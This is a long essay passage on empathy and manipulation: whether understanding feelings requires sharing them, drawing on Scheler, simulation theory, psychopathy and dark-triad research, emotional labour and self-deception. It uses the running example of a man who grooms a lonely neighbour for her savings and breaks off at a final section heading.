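Threats can be easy to make too. Criminals send huge numbers of emails claiming to have filmed the recipient through a computer's camera and demanding money to keep the video private. They can do this so easily because there is usually no video.

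## Can one understand another's feelings without being moved by them?

To pass as a devoted friend, the man next door has to understand what his neighbour feels. If understanding her grief made him grieve too, or made him want her to be all right, he might lose the will to take her savings. Empathy would then partly protect people from anyone who knew them well enough to manipulate them.

Understanding her could lead the man to share her sadness (affective empathy) or to care about her (concern). Months of acting like a devoted friend might also turn him into something like one, but that change would come from pretending and could happen even if he understood her badly. Sharing someone's feelings and caring about them are closer to what people mean when they say that empathy stops us from hurting one another. The two don't always go together, since a train passenger distressed by a screaming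 baby may want only to change carriages.

### Scheler on understanding without pity

In the opening part of *The Nature of Sympathy*, the German philosopher Max Scheler distinguishes *Nachfühlen* from *Mitgefühl*, which earlier writers had often confused. *Nachfühlen*, literally "feeling after" and translated as reproduced or vicarious feeling, means grasping what another person's feeling is like. *Mitgefühl*, or fellow-feeling, means taking part in the feeling, as we do in pity or shared joy. Fellow-feeling requires some grasp of what the other person feels, because nobody can pity suffering they haven't noticed. But we can grasp a feeling without sharing in it. Scheler thinks it makes perfect sense to tell someone, "I can quite visualize your feelings, but I have no pity for you." He adds that historians and novelists need a great gift for reproducing feelings, but needn't sympathise with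 the people they write about.

Reproducing a feeling is more than knowing that someone has it. The man could learn from a friend that his neighbour is grieving, but if he also reproduces her feeling, he grasps what her grief is like. Scheler compares this to going over a melody in one's head. There is no sound, but the person hears the melody in a way, which is more than remembering having heard it. Scheler thinks someone can similarly understand a drowning man's terror without feeling even a weak version of it.

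The comparison with a melody in the head shows at most that the man could have her grief in mind without grieving. It doesn't show that the reproduced grief would leave him unaffected, since a melody in the head can still make someone sad or set his foot tapping.

Some philosophers doubt that even this makes sense. In *I Feel You*, Jean Moritz Müller defends Scheler against two objections. The first is that nobody can feel another person's emotion without having it. Müller replies that this confuses different forms of feeling. As a loose parallel, someone who touches a wall can feel its roughness without becoming rough. The second objection is that being directly aware of an emotion doesn't tell us why the person has it, so it can't make the emotion intelligible. Müller answers that emotions are inherently connected to reasons. Grief, for instance, is grief at a loss, so someone who is aware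 of the neighbour's grief as grief is already aware that she has lost something. If these replies work, Scheler's idea is coherent, but people's minds may not actually work this way.

Scheler thinks cruelty is the clearest sign that people can understand another's feelings without sympathizing with them. A cruel person enjoys his victim's pain, and enjoys it more as he feels it increase, so he must be aware of it. Scheler contrasts cruelty with brutality, in which someone is aware of another's feelings but disregards them. Because brutality requires this awareness, someone who mistook a person for a block of wood and treated him as one wouldn't be brutal.

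The man next door is neither cruel nor brutal in exactly these senses. He takes no pleasure in his neighbour's loneliness, and he doesn't disregard it, because he studies it closely. But he doesn't treat it as a reason to help her. Cruelty is also a slightly awkward example of being unmoved, since a sadist is far from indifferent to his victim's pain. It shows that someone can understand another's suffering without feeling pity, but not that he can understand it without being moved at all.

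### Feeling without caring

People can also share a feeling without caring about the person who has it. Scheler describes how someone who arrives at a pub sad can catch the crowd's cheerfulness. He regards this as contagion, which has nothing to do with fellow-feeling, because the newcomer isn't glad for anyone. Someone may not realize until hours later that his gloom came from the company he kept.

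Scheler goes further and argues that contagion works against pity. The more another person's suffering becomes my own, the more I try to get rid of it, and the easiest way is to avoid the sight of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics* applies a similar idea to the parable of the Good Samaritan. The priest and the Levite may cross the road because they feel the wounded traveller's suffering so strongly that they have to get away from it, not because they are hard-hearted. The psychologist Martin Hoffman calls this empathic distress and thinks it has to turn into sympathy for the victim before it leads people to help.

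Hannah Arendt described a much worse case, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The men in the Nazi killing squads were mostly not sadists, so their leaders had to overcome the pity that people normally feel when they see physical suffering. According to Arendt, Heinrich Himmler's trick was to direct this pity toward the killers themselves, so that they thought about the horrible things their duty forced them to watch instead of the horrible things they did to people. If she was right, their victims' suffering distressed these men, but they kept shooting.

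The psychoanalyst Heinz Kohut took another example from the same war, the sirens on German dive bombers that terrified the people below. Haber reports in *Therapy in Exile* that Kohut mentioned them in one of his final papers as a use of empathy, which he considered value-neutral. Kohut thought of empathy as a way of gathering information about another person's inner life. That information can help a therapist treat a patient or help an air force cause panic.

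Michael Slote, who bases his ethics of caring on empathy, replies that such cases don't involve "fully developed empathic concern". That is true, but his phrase already includes concern, and the bomber designers' lack of concern doesn't show that they misunderstood what the people on the ground would feel.

A better objection is that the designers didn't need to understand much. They could have learned from experience, or from their own dislike of loud noises, that a howling aeroplane frightens people. It takes a finer understanding to see that a widow will warm to a man who asks about her husband's roses but not to one who admires her house. Someone could accept Kohut's example and still think that this finer understanding requires feeling.

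### Understanding by simulation

Simulation theory, which Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman helped to develop, gives a reason for thinking so. The theory is that we understand other people by using our own minds as models of theirs. Suppose the man wants to know how his neighbour will react if he misses his usual visit. He sets aside what she doesn't know, such as that he will be at the pub, and imagines being old and alone and listening for the doorbell. He lets his mind react, notices a sinking feeling, and concludes that she will have one too.

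On this account, the sinking feeling he has when he imagines her afternoon is his only evidence of how she feels. David Hume had a similar idea in the eighteenth century. He thought that we first form an idea of another person's passion, and that our imagination then turns it into the passion itself. Vendrell Ferran notes in *Imagination in Early Phenomenological Accounts of Empathy* that many writers today treat Theodor Lipps, a German philosopher of the early twentieth century, as a forerunner of the theory. Lipps thought we project ourselves into other people and inwardly imitate their feelings.

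Olivia Bailey ties one kind of understanding even more closely to emotion. She describes empathy as emotionally charged imagining of another person's perspective, and argues that only empathy lets us directly grasp that someone's emotion makes sense. The man may know that his neighbour still lays a place for her dead husband, and correctly predict that she will cry if a guest sits there. On Bailey's view, if imagining this stirs no emotion in him, he doesn't fully appreciate why an empty chair is worth crying over. This seems plausible, and it would mean that a completely cold manipulator misses something about his victim. But he may not need that understanding, because predicting the victim's reactions may be enough for his purposes.

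Scheler argued, against Lipps, that imitation comes too late to explain understanding, since we imitate a frightened gesture only after we have recognised it as frightened. He added that we understand a dog's joy when it wags its tail, although we have no tail with which to imitate it. He also distinguished having a feeling like someone else's from knowing that the other person has it. Two people can be sad in the same room without either realising that the other is sad.

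These arguments are weaker against modern simulation theory. In that theory, the man starts from his neighbour's situation rather than from a gesture, so he doesn't have to recognise her feeling before he can simulate it. He then attributes the result to her in a separate step. Scheler's evidence in the case of the drowning man is that we notice no terror in ourselves when we understand him, but a simulated feeling could be too brief or faint to notice.

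Scheler may even have been closer to the simulation theorists than this dispute suggests. Vendrell Ferran thinks that what Scheler calls reproduced feeling means re-living or re-enacting another person's experience, whereas Müller takes it to be an immediate awareness that doesn't require having the emotion.

### How a simulated feeling can stay harmless

A simulation theorist can agree that the man feels something and still explain how he can rob his neighbour. Simulations run "offline", so their results don't control behaviour in the usual way. Someone who imagines being thirsty doesn't normally get up for a glass of water. The man can notice the sinking feeling, use it to predict how his neighbour will react, and carry on with his plan. Her feelings would then affect him for a moment, but he wouldn't come to care about her.

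Many respectable jobs require something similar. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that psychotherapists try to understand their clients without running their lives, because doing so could harm the clients. The interrogator Hanns Scharff had to see captivity as a frightened pilot saw it, yet he reportedly used the pilot's fear of the Gestapo. People can evidently learn not to act on the feelings that such understanding arouses, though neither example shows that the person felt nothing.

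This detachment could make the man's predictions less accurate if a faint feeling is a poor guide to a strong one. Loran Nordgren, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and George Loewenstein tested a similar idea in *What Constitutes Torture?* (2011). They asked people to judge how painful it would be for a prisoner to sit in a very cold cell. People who had one arm in ice water while they answered rated the cell as more painful than people with an arm in room-temperature water did. Those who had taken their arm out of the ice water ten minutes earlier gave ratings much like those of people who had never felt it. Apparently they had already lost their sense of how bad it was. The experiment can't show which ratings were correct, though, because nobody knew how much the cell would hurt.

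A short simulation can also miss how a feeling develops. The man may imagine the neighbour's disappointment when he doesn't come, but not the night she spends wondering what she did wrong, or her call to her son in the morning. So he could easily underestimate how much trouble missing a visit will cause him.

Other mistakes don't come from detachment. If the man enjoys being alone, he may imagine her empty afternoon as restful. Feeling this more strongly would only make him more confident in his mistake. He needs to know how she differs from him. Someone overwhelmed by another person's distress may also understand it less well because he is coping with his own. So a manipulator who stays detached probably judges the intensity of a feeling less accurately, but he may understand it better in other ways.

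### Inferring a feeling, or seeing it

The usual rival to simulation is the theory theory, which holds that we work out what other people feel from a rough theory of how situations, feelings and behaviour are related. The man might know that people who have lost a husband or wife often find evenings hardest, and that his neighbour lost her husband in the spring and draws her curtains at four. He infers that she will welcome company at five. None of these steps requires him to feel anything, and a computer program could carry them out.

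General rules ignore how a person differs from others. This neighbour may have disliked her husband, or like her evenings because of the radio. But the man visits every day, so he can correct his theory. If she goes quiet when he mentions the funeral, he can talk about the garden next time. With enough visits he could learn which remarks comfort her, even if he never shared or imagined her feelings.

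Some philosophers think we often need neither inference nor simulation to know what other people feel. Dan Zahavi, who draws on Scheler, argues that in empathy we perceive it directly. Scheler wrote that we perceive shame in a blush and joy in laughter. This describes much everyday experience well, but it covers only feelings that somebody is having and showing. A manipulator also has to predict how his target will feel about something that hasn't happened yet, which requires inference or imagination.

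A patient known as SM could apparently recognise fear in photographs of faces without the usual capacity to feel it. Disease destroyed the amygdala, which is important for fear, on both sides of her brain. She hardly ever feels afraid, and she did badly when researchers first asked her to recognise fear in the photographs. Simulation theory seems to explain this well, since she couldn't produce the fear she needed as a model, but Ralph Adolphs and colleagues found in 2005 that she wasn't making normal use of the eyes in the photographs. When they told her to look at the eyes, she recognised fear as well as healthy people did. Naming the emotion in a photograph is, however, a small part of understanding someone.

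### Offenders with psychopathy

People with psychopathy are the obvious group in which to look for understanding without concern. *The anatomy of empathy*, a review of research on sharing other people's experiences, lists callousness, shallow emotions, lack of guilt, antisocial behaviour and impulsivity among the signs of the disorder. None of these signs implies a talent for understanding what others think and feel, though many people imagine that psychopaths have one.

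In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues published a brain-imaging study that compared 18 offenders with psychopathy with 26 other people. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes the three conditions that involved pain. Participants first watched clips of a hand being hurt, without special instructions. They also watched while trying to imagine what the person in the clip was feeling, and finally experienced the same kinds of painful contact themselves. The researchers could then check whether the brain areas that respond to a person's own pain also responded when that person saw someone else in pain.

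When the offenders simply watched, these areas responded less than they did in the comparison group, but the difference was much smaller when the offenders tried to imagine the other person's feelings. So the offenders seemed capable of the response, but their spontaneous response was weaker than usual.

This evidence for understanding without feeling is weaker than it may appear. A brain area that responds to a person's own pain can also respond to someone else's without the person feeling any pain. As *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* acknowledges, the evidence is purely neural, so conclusions about what the offenders understood are somewhat speculative. During passive viewing, they may have known that the hand hurt, or they may hardly have thought about it. And if their later response was a simulated feeling, they understood the pain partly by feeling it, as Goldman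 would expect. On that reading, the study shows that some people can avoid sharing another's feelings until they want to share them.

Later research has mostly supported the contrast between spontaneous and deliberate responses. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* criticises earlier studies for only recording how people reacted to pictures or noises while doing nothing else. A weak reaction under those conditions might mean that psychopathic people can't respond, but it might equally mean that they are less attentive or less motivated. The paper concludes that they can respond when asked, hence its subtitle, "all you have to do is ask". *Dissociating Empathy From Perspective-Taking* likewise attributes the reduced empathy of psychopathic and narcissistic people to motivation rather than inability.

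The same contrast seems to apply to perspective-taking, which involves thoughts more than feelings. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites research by Lindsay Drayton and colleagues in which psychopathic offenders could take another's perspective deliberately but were less inclined to do so automatically. Psychopaths may therefore often fail to notice what other people think until it becomes useful to them.

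*Rational, emotional, or both?* also shows that different psychopathic traits can predict different moral decisions. Its participants faced dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one person to save others. Interpersonal and antisocial traits predicted different decisions from emotional traits such as callousness, but only when participants also received information about other people's emotions. Such information apparently affects psychopathic people's choices, though not in the same way for all of them.

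Few of these studies tested whether the participants understood anyone correctly. *Neural responses to morally laden interactions in female inmates with psychopathy* tested this with women in prison, who judged scenes in which people helped or harmed one another. Women with high psychopathy scores were about as accurate and confident as those with low scores. Two brain regions that researchers associate with emotion responded at least as strongly in them. But activity in regions concerned with emotion and with understanding other people was less closely coordinated across their brains, and the researchers describe the networks as largely disconnected.

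That would make sense if these women understood what they saw but didn't connect it to feelings that might guide their behaviour. But telling help from harm is much easier than working out what will make a particular widow trust you, and the study's task may have been too simple to reveal a difference.

### Dark empaths

Most people who manipulate others don't have psychopathy. Psychologists also measure milder versions of its traits in the general population, usually along with narcissism (an inflated sense of one's importance) and Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to use people). They call the three the dark triad.

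*Cognitive Empathy and the Dark Triad* explains how people with Dark Triad traits might understand others without feeling much for them. It draws on a model in which empathy has two routes: an affective route that is fast, automatic and takes little energy, and a cognitive route that is slow and takes effort and attention. People who rarely use the affective route can still use the cognitive one when they have a goal, such as manipulating someone. *Dark Empaths and Intimate Partner Violence* similarly calls cognitive empathy a value-neutral capacity that people can use to help or to exploit.

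Surveys don't consistently show that people with dark traits are good at it. *Cold hearts and dark minds* reviews studies of how the traits correlate with empathy. A correlation of −1 would mean a perfect tendency for people with more of a trait to have less empathy, 0 would mean no such tendency, and 1 would mean a perfect tendency in the other direction. Three of the studies produced these figures:

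| Participants | Trait | Affective empathy | Cognitive empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 262 women in the United Kingdom | Psychopathy | −0.22 | −0.31 |
| | Machiavellianism | −0.14 | −0.16 |
| | Narcissism | −0.15 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| 263 students in Serbia | Psychopathy | −0.52 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| | Machiavellianism | −0.29 | 0.13 |
| | Narcissism | −0.18 | 0.24 |
| 733 people in several parts of the world | Psychopathy | −0.12 | −0.57 |

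All the correlations with affective empathy are negative, so people with more of these traits tended to report sharing others' feelings less. The results for cognitive empathy vary much more. The Serbian figures for psychopathy match the popular idea of someone who understands others' feelings but doesn't share them. In the largest of the three surveys, though, psychopathy was correlated much more strongly with poor understanding of others' feelings than with not sharing them. The studies used different questionnaires, which may explain part of the disagreement.

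Even the highest positive correlation, 0.24 for narcissism, means that the trait accounts for less than 6% of the variation in cognitive empathy. The questionnaires also ask people to describe themselves, and narcissists may think they understand others unusually well because they have a high opinion of their abilities in general.

Averages can also hide people who don't fit the trend. Heym, Firth and colleagues (2019), in *Empathy at the Heart of Darkness*, had asked 301 people, 262 of them women, about their dark traits and their empathy, to find out whether a lack of empathy was the common core of the dark triad. In *The Dark Empath* (2021), Nadja Heym and another group of colleagues surveyed 991 people and used a statistical method that sorts people with similar patterns of scores into groups. It produced four:

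| Group | Dark traits | Empathy | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark triad | High | Low | 128 |
| Dark empaths | High | High | 175 |
| Empaths | Low | High | 357 |
| Typical | Low | Average | 331 |

More than half of the people with high dark traits were therefore in the high-empathy group, which suggests that low empathy isn't essential to having dark traits. This doesn't mean that half of all manipulators are empathetic, because the boundaries between the groups depend on the statistical model and the sample.

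The dark empaths scored above the typical group on affective as well as cognitive empathy. If they described themselves accurately, they share other people's feelings quite readily, unlike the cold but perceptive person the name has led some people to imagine. They are more relevant to whether someone can share others' feelings and still be willing to use them, and the survey suggests that some people can.

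The dark empaths were less aggressive than the dark triad group, so their empathy may have restrained them somewhat. The survey can't establish this, because it compared different people at one time and didn't include observations of how they treated anyone. The dark empaths still reported more indirect aggression than people with low dark traits. Indirect aggression includes making someone feel guilty, leaving them out and making malicious jokes about them, which is easier when you know what will hurt them.

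## What does pretending to care do to the target and to the pretender?

A man who wants his lonely neighbour's savings won't get them just by understanding her loneliness. She also has to believe that he cares about her, and he has to keep up that appearance until he has the money.

### From loneliness to a signature

A man who is pretending to care about his neighbour notices that she keeps him talking at the gate, especially on Sundays, and that her face falls when he says he has to go. Throop and Zahavi, in *Dark and Bright Empathy*, distinguish seeing what someone feels from knowing why they feel it. For example, you can see that a person is angry before you find out that somebody has vandalised their car. The man can likewise see the neighbour's sadness, but he has to ask a few casual questions to learn that her son used to ring on Sundays and has stopped.

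The next Sunday he knocks on her door with a bag of plums. He asks about her son, looks pained when she answers, and a week later remembers what she said. She starts to confide in him. She tells him about the quarrel with her son, her fear of ending up in a nursing home and, because the fear is partly about money, how much she has in the bank. Each thing she tells him helps him choose what to say next. Confiding in him probably also makes her fonder of him. In a 1994 review of research on self-disclosure, Nancy Collins and Lynn Carol Miller found that people confide more in those they like, and also come to like people because they have confided in them.

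After a year of Sundays, she is sure that he wants what is best for her. She has some reason to be, because someone indifferent to her would have stopped coming long ago, but a man who wanted her savings would have kept coming too. Suppose that nine in ten neighbours who turn up with plums mean well and one in ten is after money. If half of the well-meaning ones and all of the others still visit every week after a year, the chance that a weekly visitor means well falls from 90% to about 82%. His persistence should therefore make her slightly less sure of him than she was on the first Sunday.

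Then he offers to look after her money if she puts it in his name. She would refuse a stranger who suggested this, but she signs because she thinks he cares about her.

Most of what led the neighbour to sign was true. She was lonely, her son had stopped ringing, and the visits cheered her up. The man read her feelings correctly, as a good friend would have. But he faked his motive, and her reason for trusting him depended on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Claudia Mills, who thinks a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good". His year of kindness would have been a good reason to trust him if he had been kind for her sake.

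The trickery account counts this as manipulation because her belief that he cares is false, and her gratitude and trust don't fit what he is doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that charm is a harder case for the account, because charming people doesn't obviously put them in a faulty state. If a funny guest makes his host laugh and then asks for a lift home, the host likes him for being good company, which he is. The neighbour might also enjoy the man's visits and give him £50 for his birthday without making a mistake. But when she hands over her savings, she is relying on a belief about what he will do with them.

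A target who discovers the deception may lose more than money. In 2016, Monica Whitty and Tom Buchanan published interviews with 20 people whom criminals had courted online under false identities. Most found losing the relationship more upsetting than losing money, and some compared it to a death. Many got little sympathy from family and friends. Seven of the 20 had lost no money but were still harmed, so feigned affection can hurt people even when the fraud fails. Twenty interviews can't show how common these reactions are.

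It is less clear whether she is worse off if she never finds out. She has had a year of pleasant afternoons and may die before she needs the savings. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1970 that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed, so the betrayal must have been bad before we discovered it. On his view, the betrayal was bad for the neighbour all along. Someone who thinks that only experiences can harm us would have to say that the man did her good until she needed the savings.

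### Dowding's condition and the tired nurse

The political theorist Keith Dowding approaches manipulation by asking what honest persuasion in a democracy requires. His conditions forbid persuaders to appeal to reasons they don't accept or to emotions they don't share. He discusses such emotional appeals in *Emotional appeals in politics and deliberation* (2018). The man next door clearly breaks the second condition, since he appeals to an affection he doesn't return.

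Taken literally, the rule also condemns some people who do nothing wrong. A surgeon may try to frighten a smoker by telling him he could lose his leg. She has given the warning hundreds of times and feels no fear herself, but she thinks he ought to be afraid. It seems better to require only that persuaders think the emotion fits the situation.

Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, loosen the rule about reasons in a similar way. They require a speaker to offer reasons that she herself finds suitable, even if they don't settle the matter for her, so a teetotaller can recommend a local brewery's beer over a large manufacturer's. They also require "testimonial honesty", meaning that the speaker must intend to give relevant and truthful information and must not hide anything that bears on her intentions.

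A tired nurse is a good test of these conditions. Near the end of a twelve-hour shift, she sits with a patient who is frightened about his operation and gently tells him she knows how hard the waiting is. She feels none of the warmth she shows, and mostly she wants to go home.

If she is only comforting him, she isn't trying to persuade him of anything, so Dowding's rule doesn't apply. But if she also wants him to take a prescribed sedative that will help him, she is appealing to a warmth she doesn't share, and under the literal rule she is a manipulator. She passes the looser version because she thinks that a frightened man deserves comfort and that he has good reason to feel safe with her.

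The looser version seems right, because the patient trusts her to answer his bell and to speak up if something goes wrong, and she will. She feigns a warm feeling, but concern doesn't require one. If she stays at his bedside for his sake when she could be sitting in the staff room, she is concerned about him. He may wrongly think that his fear moves her, but he has little to lose by that mistake.

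Dowding and Oprea also propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" for measuring how manipulative an influence is. We can apply the basic idea by imagining that each person reveals what they are doing. The nurse could say, "I'm worn out, but I'm going to see you through this," and the patient might trust her just as much. If the man next door told his neighbour he visits for her savings, she would keep her money.

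The nurse's case changes if the hospital pays her a bonus for each patient who joins a drug trial, and she uses the same soft voice to get a signature from a man who would otherwise refuse. She is then much more like the man next door. Real fondness for the patient wouldn't make her appeal honest, since she would still be hiding the bonus. So whether someone shares the emotion they appeal to doesn't by itself determine whether the appeal is manipulative.

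A nurse is an intermediate case if she doesn't care whether her patient lives and is kind only because her supervisor is listening. The patient is wrong about her motive, but the supervisor gives her a reason to look after him properly. Nobody gives the man a similar reason to treat the neighbour well, because he has made sure that she depends on his goodwill alone.

### Negotiating with or without sympathy

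Pretending to care also affects the pretender. We should ask whether caring would put a manipulator at a disadvantage before we ask whether he can avoid it.

Being good at reading feelings may help people exploit others. Scientific American's *Using empathy to use people* describes a study by Sara Konrath and colleagues in which people who were better at identifying emotions from photographs of eyes were also more inclined to manipulate and use others. In another study, by Yuki Nozaki and Masuo Koyasu, two players in a virtual game of catch snubbed both the participant and another player. The participant could then advise the other snubbed player on whether to give up money to punish the two who had snubbed them. Emotionally intelligent participants who wanted revenge encouraged the other player to give up the money.

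Unlike these studies, *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues, 2008) separates understanding from caring. It reports three studies of negotiations between business students. In the first, 35 pairs negotiated the sale of a petrol station. The buyer's maximum price was below the owner's minimum, so they couldn't agree on price alone. But the owner wanted the money for a sailing trip and would need a job afterwards, and the buyer needed managers. Pairs who discovered this by talking could agree on a lower price and a future job for the owner, and 24 pairs did so.

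Pairs who scored higher on perspective-taking in a questionnaire were more likely to find the deal. When the researchers looked at the two roles separately, only the buyer's score mattered, perhaps because the buyer has to draw out the owner's plans. Pairs who scored higher on empathy, which the questionnaire measured mainly as feeling sorry for people in trouble, tended to do worse, although this could have been chance.

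The other two studies tested the effect of instructions. In one, 76 new pairs negotiated over the petrol station. The researchers told some buyers to imagine what the owner was thinking, some to imagine what the owner was feeling, and the rest to concentrate on their own role. In the other, 73 pairs played a recruiter and a job candidate negotiating eight issues, and the recruiters received similar instructions. Four of the issues mattered more to one side than to the other. For example, a bonus was worth up to 4,000 points to the candidate and 1,600 to the recruiter, while holidays were the reverse, so both could gain by trading one for the other.

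| Instruction | Petrol station: deals | Owner's satisfaction (out of 7) | Job: recruiter's points | Job: candidate's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own role | 39% | 5.0 | 5,515 | 5,446 |
| Other's feelings | 54% | 6.3 | 5,092 | 6,619 |
| Other's thoughts | 76% | 5.7 | 6,220 | 5,930 |

Buyers who imagined the owner's thoughts made many more deals than those who focused on their own role. Recruiters who imagined the candidate's thoughts earned more for themselves and left the candidate better off, while those who imagined the candidate's feelings helped only the candidate.

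The evidence that empathy does harm is weaker than the averages make it look. The empathic recruiters' low score could have been chance, and so could the difference in deals between the two groups of buyers who thought about the owner. The instructions to imagine feelings may also not have made anyone care. Galinsky and colleagues still suggest that a person does best when he takes the perspective of an opponent who already feels empathy for him, though they didn't test this. The man next door is trying to arrange that situation, but he wants a deal that suits only him, while their negotiators could succeed by finding deals that suited both sides.

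The neighbour's satisfaction also matters more to the man than the owners' did to the students, who negotiated only once. Owners were most satisfied with their treatment when the buyer had thought about their feelings. Galinsky and colleagues note that this goodwill could lead to better deals later, and the man needs it to last a year. If he concentrates on the neighbour's interests and ignores her feelings, he may understand what she wants done with her money, but she may never trust him to do it.

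Empathy can even be more useful than perspective-taking. Gilin, Maddux and colleagues (2013), in *When to Use Your Head and When to Use Your Heart*, report that perspective-taking helped people more in a war game, where they had to work out what an opponent intended. Empathy helped more in a game about forming coalitions, where they had to judge how strong the relationships between people were. In a further study, perspective-takers were more accurate about others' thoughts and empathic people were more accurate about their feelings. The man has to judge whether the neighbour trusts him more than her son, which is closer to the coalition game. He might misjudge this if he switched off his empathy to protect himself.

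### Acting a feeling every working day

Many people who aren't manipulators display feelings they don't have because their jobs require it. In *The Managed Heart* (1983), the sociologist Arlie Hochschild called this emotional labour. She studied flight attendants, who had to be friendly however passengers behaved, and distinguished two ways of doing it. In surface acting, a person changes only what others can see, for example by smiling while annoyed. In deep acting, the person tries to produce the feeling itself. Trainers at Delta Air Lines told attendants to think of the cabin as their living room and the passengers as guests, and an attendant could imagine that a rude passenger was afraid of flying.

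Hochschild worried that workers who had to seem caring could burn out if they threw themselves completely into the role, and could feel like frauds or become cynical if they kept their distance.

Later research suggests that surface acting is the more harmful method. In 2011, Ute Hülsheger and Anna Schewe combined the results of 95 studies. Workers who did more surface acting tended to have more exhaustion and other signs of poor well-being, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5, and they performed slightly worse at work. Deep acting had little connection with poor well-being, and workers who did more of it tended to have more convincing displays and more satisfied customers. Most such studies can't show whether surface acting causes exhaustion, because workers who are already exhausted may be unable to do anything but fake a smile.

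The man next door can choose between the same two methods. If he only fakes the expression, he has to watch himself for a whole afternoon every week, and his neighbour may notice when he slips. If he instead looked at her and thought of his own grandmother, he would probably seem more sincere and find the visits less tiring, but only because he had made himself feel some real tenderness.

He might cope better than the flight attendants, who couldn't choose their passengers or walk out during a flight. He can stop visiting whenever he likes, and he expects a large reward. Some liars also enjoy fooling people. Actors regularly cry on stage and then go out to dinner, so a feeling produced on purpose doesn't have to affect what someone does afterwards.

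But the neighbour really does need help, unlike an actor's colleague on stage, and she might ask the man to drive her to the hospital while he is feeling tender towards her. Deep acting also works by finding reasons to feel something. To warm to her, he has to concentrate on what is likeable or sad about her, and those same qualities would give him second thoughts.

Even surface acting may change the pretender a little. In 2022, Nicholas Coles and colleagues reported an experiment with 3,878 people in 19 countries. Those who copied a smile from a photograph, or moved their face muscles into one, felt slightly happier. But feeling slightly happier won't necessarily make a pretender care what happens to his target.

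### Coming to believe the part

The man could also change what he believes about himself. In 2019, Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele published two experiments on this, with 688 participants in total. People took a demanding test of their thinking, and half then learned that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. When asked privately how well they thought they had done, those who expected to persuade others were more overconfident than the rest. The researchers also gave some people imperfect feedback on their results, which raised or lowered their confidence. Those whose confidence rose became more persuasive.

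Schwardmann, van der Weele and Egon Tripodi later found a similar effect at international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign each team a side. Debaters became more confident in their side and more inclined to believe facts that supported it. Hearing the opposing arguments for an hour didn't remove the effect.

William von Hippel and Robert Trivers offered an evolutionary explanation for such findings in 2011. They argued that people evolved to deceive themselves because it makes them better at deceiving others. A person who believes his own story doesn't show signs of lying, such as nervousness, and doesn't have to keep track of both the truth and the story. He may also get off more lightly if others find out the story is false, because people punish honest mistakes less than deliberate lies.

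Critics have questioned whether people need to believe their own lies to get away with them. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found in 2006 that people distinguish lies from truths only 54% of the time on average, when guessing would get 50%. If ordinary lies are so hard to detect, liars gain little by believing them. Von Hippel and Trivers replied that most of these experiments involve strangers with little at stake and no chance to ask questions. The neighbour has known the man for a year and can question him whenever she likes, so she might do better, but only if she thinks to check whether he is lying.

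The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen argues that self-deception is an evolutionary by-product of other features of the mind. Steven Pinker accepts that it could help people fool an audience, but points out that a false belief counts as self-deception only if the person also has an accurate belief somewhere in his mind. In Schwardmann and van der Weele's first experiment, people's estimates rose when they expected to persuade others, but this doesn't show that they also knew the truth.

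In the man's case, this dispute matters less than what he would come to believe. Overconfident test-takers thought they had done better than they had, and debaters thought their side was right. Neither belief required them to care about anybody. The man could similarly tell himself that he is the only person who looks after his neighbour, that her son doesn't deserve the money, and that she would want her only friend to have it. He would then believe that he cared about her, which would make him more convincing, while still planning to take her savings.

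The charge of deception would also be more complicated if the man sincerely thought he was devoted to his neighbour. On Thomas Carson's definition, roughly, a deceiver doesn't believe the falsehood himself, so the man would no longer be deceiving her about his devotion, though he might still be deceiving her about his plans. She would be just as mistaken and just as likely to lose the money.

### Hunters who imitate their prey

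Some hunters have reason to worry that imitating another creature will change them. In *Soul Hunters*, Willerslev describes how the Yukaghirs, a small indigenous people in north-eastern Siberia, imitate the animals they hunt. A hunter called Spiridon wore an elk-hide coat with the hair on the outside and covered his skis with elk skin so they would sound like an elk in the snow. He rocked from side to side until a female elk and her calf came towards him, then shot them both. He later told Willerslev that he had seen a beautiful young woman inviting him to her home, and that he would have died if he had gone with her.

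The hunter has to be enough like an elk to attract one, but he must remember that he is a man with a rifle. According to Willerslev, hunters are always trying to balance crossing over to the animal's side against keeping their own identity.

In a 2015 article, Willerslev and Nils Bubandt used such hunts, along with political violence in Indonesia, to argue that people often use empathy to deceive. They call this tactical empathy, and also apply the term to internet scammers and seducers. Throop and Zahavi agree that empathy can serve deception, but object that philosophers such as Max Scheler recognised this a century earlier. They also think Bubandt and Willerslev confuse several things, including imitating someone, identifying with them and imagining their point of view. For example, someone can imagine how Barack Obama felt about leaving office without copying his posture. An internet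 scammer, unlike most seducers, may hardly ever see his victim's face.

This objection matters for the pretender because some of these activities may be more likely than others to change him. A scammer who only writes messages doesn't have to control his face or voice, or watch the victim react. Spiridon used his whole body in front of the animal. The man next door is more like Spiridon, though his deception lasts a year.

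It is hard to know how literally to take the hunters' fear. In e-flux's *Laughing at the Spirits in North Siberia*, Willerslev admits he left the hunters' jokes about spirits out of his books because they threatened his argument that anthropologists should take such beliefs seriously. At one offering before a hunt, an old hunting leader threw tobacco, tea and vodka into the fire and insulted his helping-spirit while demanding prey, and everyone burst out laughing. They may still have been afraid, since people joke about things that frighten them, and joking may itself be a way to keep some distance.

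Another of Willerslev's hunters worried about the effects of killing rather than imitation. In a passage from *Soul Hunters* quoted in Works in Progress' *On the origins of empathy for other species* (2023), he tells Willerslev that they are "turning into greedy predators, just like wolves". He says that even 200 sables wouldn't satisfy them and suggests that they stop hunting for a week or so. Unlike Spiridon, who feared going over to his prey's side, he was afraid that he would stop caring how many animals he killed. Both could happen to a manipulator. If he repeatedly treats affection as a way to get money, he may become less able to value it when it is real.

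### How a manipulator might stay unchanged

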